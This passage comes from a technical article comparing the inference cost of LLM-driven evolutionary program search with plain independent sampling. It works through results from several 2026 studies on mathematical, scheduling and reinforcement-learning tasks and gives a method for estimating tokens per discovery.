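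The team also kept the evolution but replaced the language model with random changes to the code, such as inserting an operation or swapping an argument. After more than 50 million programs, every run had levelled off at least 240 vectors short of the full set. This was better than the researchers expected, but they had spent a lot of effort tuning the mutations to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable. Random mutation uses no tokens, but testing 50 million programs at 14 seconds each, as in the FunSearch run, takes about 190,000 processor-hours.

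### Nine problems at $20 each

Simple methods did much better in a test with equal spending. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each of three methods $20 of model use per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One was independent sampling. Another, conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches of 20. Each new prompt includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors, so the model gets feedback but nothing selects for high scores. The method starts over after ten batches.

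The third method, ShinkaEvolve, tried 500 to 800 programs per problem. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. The team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive at the defaults. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts.

| Problem | Better is | Record before AlphaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
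| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.88922 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | lower | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
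| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | higher | 0.036 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 438 | 438 | 402 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.634 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Some of these wins would not count as discoveries. On the kissing number problem, sampling's 438 beat ShinkaEvolve's 402, but both are far below the 592 already known.

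Counting the problems on which each method beat the pre-AlphaEvolve record is a more useful way to estimate the cost of a discovery. Independent sampling beat the record on two problems, and the other two methods each beat it on four. Each method had a total budget of $180, so each record cost $90 with independent sampling and $45 with either of the others. By this measure, showing the model earlier programs halved the cost, and ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection did not reduce it further.

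These prices don't predict the cost of new records, because AlphaEvolve had already shown that all nine could be beaten. The difference between two and four successes is also small, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

The prompt and the formulation could matter more than the method. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known sum in three of three runs with its own expert prompt and in one of three with the short prompt. The same expert prompt made both sampling methods perform worse. When the researchers let the programs search a larger class of functions for the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for the same $20. If one method in a comparison has a better prompt or formulation, an improvement that came from people can therefore be wrongly attributed to the search method.

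Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two competitions, while conditioned sampling did so in six. On ten optimisation tasks from AtCoder contests, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Each method was limited to 50 programs in the AtCoder test, which gives an evolutionary search little chance to build on what it finds.

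### Six hundred runs priced in tokens

Oved and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used the 600 logged runs whose token counts appear in an earlier section, covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods, and added 8,000 independent samples for each task. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, so a test with equal numbers of programs gave evolution roughly six times the inference.

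Evolutionary search and plain sampling were compared at the same budget of B tokens. For evolutionary search, the budget was divided among k runs, and each run's best score was recorded after B / k tokens. The result for each k was averaged over the different sets of k runs a user might get from the 40 available, and the k with the best average was used. Plain sampling got as many attempts as fit within B tokens. Scorer exploits were removed from both methods' results.

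The table shows evolution's score divided by sampling's, as a range across the three methods. The last column shows how much sampling improved with the final doubling of its attempts.

| Task | Equal programs, gpt-5-mini | Equal tokens, gpt-5-mini | Equal tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Equal tokens, gemini-2.5-flash | Last doubling of samples, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – | +1.37% |
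| Sending data between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 | +3.63% |
| Packing circles | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – | +0.00% |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 | +0.44% |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 | +0.38% |

With gpt-5-mini and equal tokens, evolutionary search led plain sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In one combination, sampling was slightly ahead, though within the margin of error. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolutionary search led by 23% to 28%.

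Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage largely vanishes when both methods use the same number of tokens. But with equal numbers of programs, the two methods were already within 5% of each other in 11 of the 15 combinations. Correcting for a sixfold difference in inference lowered the average ratio of their scores only from 1.09 to 1.07. By this stage, extra attempts barely improve sampling's scores, so the correction could not change them much.

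### Why the window favours sampling

Oved and colleagues could compare the methods only up to the 28 to 48 million tokens per task that their plain samples had used. The 40 evolutionary runs for each combination together used 194 million tokens on average, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Forty million tokens is enough for about 1,400 proposals, or seven full runs.

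By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. A larger budget would probably have widened the gap, so Oved and colleagues treat their ratios as lower bounds. The choice of k inflates the ratios, though, since users don't know the best split before they start.

Counting all tokens equally also favors sampling if the user's budget is in dollars, because input tokens cost less than output tokens and a proposal is probably mostly input, whereas a sample has a short prompt. Reasoning alone makes up 24% to 47% of a sample's tokens, compared with 8% to 14% of a proposal's. As an invented example, suppose a proposal has 22,000 input and 6,000 output tokens, and a sample has 1,500 and 3,500. At gpt-5-mini's prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens, the proposal costs 1.75 cents and the sample 0.74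 cents. The proposal uses 5.6 times as many tokens but costs only 2.4 times as much, and discounts for cached input would narrow the cost gap further.

### A small lead can save a lot of inference

Scores usually grow much more slowly than costs, so a 5% higher score does not mean a 5% lower cost. With an exponential tail, for example, the best score from n samples grows only as ln n. The conversion factor must therefore be calculated from the cost of reaching a fixed score.

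The gain from sampling's last doubling gives a rough idea of how much a lead is worth. If each further doubling adds the same percentage g, sampling catches up with a score L times as high after

ln L / ln(1 + g)

doublings. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, g is 3.63%, so a 5% lead takes 1.4 doublings to close, or 2.6 times the tokens. On transaction scheduling, a 4% lead takes far more:

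| Task and method | Evolution's lead | Sampling's gain per doubling | Tokens sampling would need to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions, AdaEvolve | 5% | 3.63% | 2.6 times as many |
| Transactions, EvoX | 4% | 0.44% | about 490 times |
| Heilbronn, AdaEvolve | 23% | 1.37% | about 38,000 times |
| Circles, AdaEvolve | 4% | 0.00% | no estimate possible |

These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Rounding in the 4% lead on transactions could by itself move its result anywhere from about 230 to 1,000, and nobody has checked whether the gains stay constant over so many doublings. Even so, two leads of about the same size can clearly correspond to very different savings.

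A very small difference in score can determine whether a result counts as a discovery. In the test by Gideoni and colleagues, conditioned sampling found a circle packing only 0.15% better than the one independent sampling found. The old record lay between them, so only conditioned sampling's result counted as an improvement.

### Reading the cost off the curves

Anyone with the logs can measure the saving directly instead of extrapolating.

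1. Fix the target score before looking at the results.
2. For each evolutionary run, find the number of tokens it had used when its best score first reached the target. A run that never got there counts with all its tokens.
3. Add up these tokens and divide by the number of runs that succeeded. This gives the tokens per success.
4. For independent sampling, divide the tokens per sample by the share of samples that reach the target.

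Suppose four evolutionary runs may each use up to 5 million tokens. One reaches the target after 1 million, another after 3 million, and two use all 5 million without reaching it. Evolution therefore uses (1 + 3 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 7 million tokens per success. If 4 of 8,000 plain samples reach the target and each takes 5,000 tokens, sampling uses 2,000 × 5,000 = 10 million tokens per success, so evolution uses 30% fewer for this target. A lower target might reverse the result, because a sample takes far fewer tokens than an evolutionary proposal.

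If no sample reaches the target, the data give only a lower limit on the tokens needed per success. After 8,000 failures, the chance of success per sample could still be as high as 3 in 8,000, so a success would take at least about 13 million tokens on average.

Published graphs usually plot the average best score against tokens. Dividing the number of tokens at which the plain sampling curve reaches the target score by the number at which the evolutionary search curve does gives a useful estimate of the saving. This only approximates the ratio of tokens per success, because the average score can reach the target while many runs are still below it.

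The published numbers allow a rough version of this comparison for the Heilbronn problem. EvoX runs averaged 0.0296 after 200 iterations, or about 4.5 million tokens per run, and the best of all 40 runs scored 0.0352. At equal tokens, EvoX scored 1.28 times as high as sampling. EvoX's score could not have been above 0.0352, so sampling scored at most 0.0352 / 1.28 = 0.0275 with its full budget of about 33 million tokens. Assuming these figures come from the same runs, one EvoX run scored higher on average than sampling did, with about a seventh of the tokens.

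### Keeping only the best program

Even if feedback helps, a search may not need islands, archives or elaborate rules for choosing parents. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a method that keeps only one program at a time. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

The control, repeated sampling, uses the same number of model answers as evolutionary search but always edits the original program. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so their costs per answer should be similar unless the best program grows much longer. This control isolates the benefit of building on improvements better than sampling programs written from scratch would.

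With three repetitions per method, hill sampling beat repeated sampling on packing 26 circles and on the minimum overlap problem. The difference was not significant on sums and differences of sets, where no method exceeded 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The team suspects that the starting code misled the model by searching small integers, while the best known sets are spread over a much larger range. A separate run with another model, no starting code and a hint about this reached 99%.

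Beck and colleagues then added features of larger systems to the search on the minimum overlap problem. They tried keeping several top programs, adding random or unusually different ones, evolving separate populations, and showing the model its code's output. None of these gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. However, they chose this problem because it needed the fewest rounds, and separate populations might help more in a long search that gets stuck.

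Hill sampling is simple but not especially cheap. Its best circle packing took 7,168 answers and four and a half hours on eight H100 GPUs, which costs $73 to $109 at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. FrugalEvo reached a nearly identical sum for $0.55, with the caveats given earlier. Hill sampling's minimum overlap result took 12 hours on the same hardware, or $192 to $288. At 0.380898, it beat AlphaEvolve's bound but not the best published one.

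A test on a biological problem also favoured a simple feedback loop. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a model design algorithms for finding short patterns in DNA, and required it to write down hypotheses and predictions and compare them with the results. He preregistered tests that removed parts of this procedure. Seven of the ten versions with feedback failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full procedure did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The version with the best score and the most value per token saw only the problem, the required interface and the last attempt. This is a single-author preprint about one task, and the system isn't an evolutionary search, but it is further evidence that simple feedback can work better than a more elaborate procedure.

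### When testing costs more than writing

Some of evolutionary search's largest reported leads over plain sampling come from a task where each program takes a long time to test. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that set what a simulated robot or game character observes and how training rewards it. Each program's score was how often controllers trained with it, from three random starting points, completed the task. The evolutionary search tried 30 programs, and the control tried 30 independently sampled programs with the same amount of training.

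| Task | Independent samples, average | Best evolved program, during the search | Best evolved program, retrained ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an object next to another | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Several steps across rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot recovering from pushes | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Robot arm following a moving target | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

The table compares the average sample with the best evolved program, which exaggerates the gap. Jaswal and colleagues report that the best of the 30 samples was also far behind on every task, but they show this only in a graph. The robot arm task had the same amount of training both times, so its drop from 67% to 45% is probably due to selecting the winner on noisy scores. The two game tasks had more training in the last column, which may explain their rise.

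Both methods got the same number of programs and the same training, but evolution used more tokens because each prompt included the parent program, the best programs so far and recent failures. A search cost $3 to $11 in model use. If generating a sample cost a sixth as much as generating an evolved program, the model spending for 30 evolved programs would have paid for 180 samples. But each sample also needs training, and a search on the robot tasks took 6 to 7 GPU-hours, or about $16 at $2.50 per hour. Counting both costs, the same budget would have paid for only about 35 to 45 samples, and so few extra attempts would probably not have changed the result.

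The search's low success rate is a bigger problem. When Jaswal and colleagues ran five searches on the task with several rooms, two found strong programs and three stayed below 10%, which is one success per 75 programs. If plain sampling also produced one strong program in 75, a set of 30 samples would contain none 67% of the time. The test therefore can't show that evolution needed fewer programs than plain sampling on this task. The evidence is better for the object-placing task, where all five searches reached at least 87%.

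### Why the results differ

The studies charged the two sides for different things:

| Study | What was equal | What could differ | Which side this helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | programs | prompt length | evolution, slightly |
| Gideoni and colleagues | dollars of model use | evaluator time | depends on the cost of testing |
| Oved and colleagues | tokens | prices of input and output | sampling |
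| Beck and colleagues | model answers | length of the program in the prompt | hill sampling, if its program grows |
| Jaswal and colleagues | programs and training | tokens | evolution, slightly on the robot tasks |

How cost is counted explains only part of the disagreement. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution's average ratio was 1.31 with equal programs and 1.30 with equal tokens, so the choice of unit made little difference. With gpt-5-mini, the average ratio was 1.07 with equal tokens, although the two averages cover partly different tasks.

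Evolution's advantage over sampling depended heavily on the model. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, evolution was about level with sampling when both used gpt-5-mini, but 53% to 59% ahead when both used gemini-2.5-flash. The larger lead could mean that gemini-2.5-flash was better at improving programs or that it was worse at writing them from scratch. These are separate skills, according to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much it will gain from feedback.

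The comparison also depends on the task. Oved and colleagues think evolution did well on the Heilbronn problem because editing a good program keeps improving the results there for a long time. On their other tasks with gpt-5-mini, a fresh sample was almost as good as an edit. A ceiling on scores can also hide differences between methods. The best circle packings all score close to 2.636, so no method can lead by much, even if it reaches that score with far less inference.

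### What this means for the conversion factor

People would need the same number of hours for a discovery whichever method the computer used. H therefore cancels when comparing two methods on the same result:

K_evolution / K_sampling = (T / s) / (c / p),

where c is the number of tokens per sample and p is the share of samples that reach the target. For an EvoX score of 0.0296 on the Heilbronn problem, this ratio is probably below one seventh.

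For an easy target, the ratio can be above one. If one sample in 100 succeeds and each sample takes 5,000 tokens, sampling needs 500,000 tokens per success. At 28,000 tokens per proposal, an evolutionary search would have to succeed within about 18 proposals on average to match that. If the search took longer, a K based on it would overstate the inference the discovery required.

No one has published a test of this kind for FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors, and running one would take a lot of compute. If each run used 2 million programs, FunSearch's rate of one success in 35 runs is one per 70 million programs. Showing with 95% confidence that plain sampling succeeds less often would take about 210 million samples without a success. At 300 tokens each, that is 63 billion tokens, about twice the estimated 32 billion used for the discovery.

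A user with a new problem can run a much smaller test first. Drawing 400 independent samples of 5,000 tokens each uses 2 million tokens, or 5% of a 40-million-token budget. If some of them reach the target, plain sampling may be enough. If the best score stops rising well below the target, a simple search that builds on the best program is a reasonable next step, and a more elaborate search can wait until the simple one stops improving.
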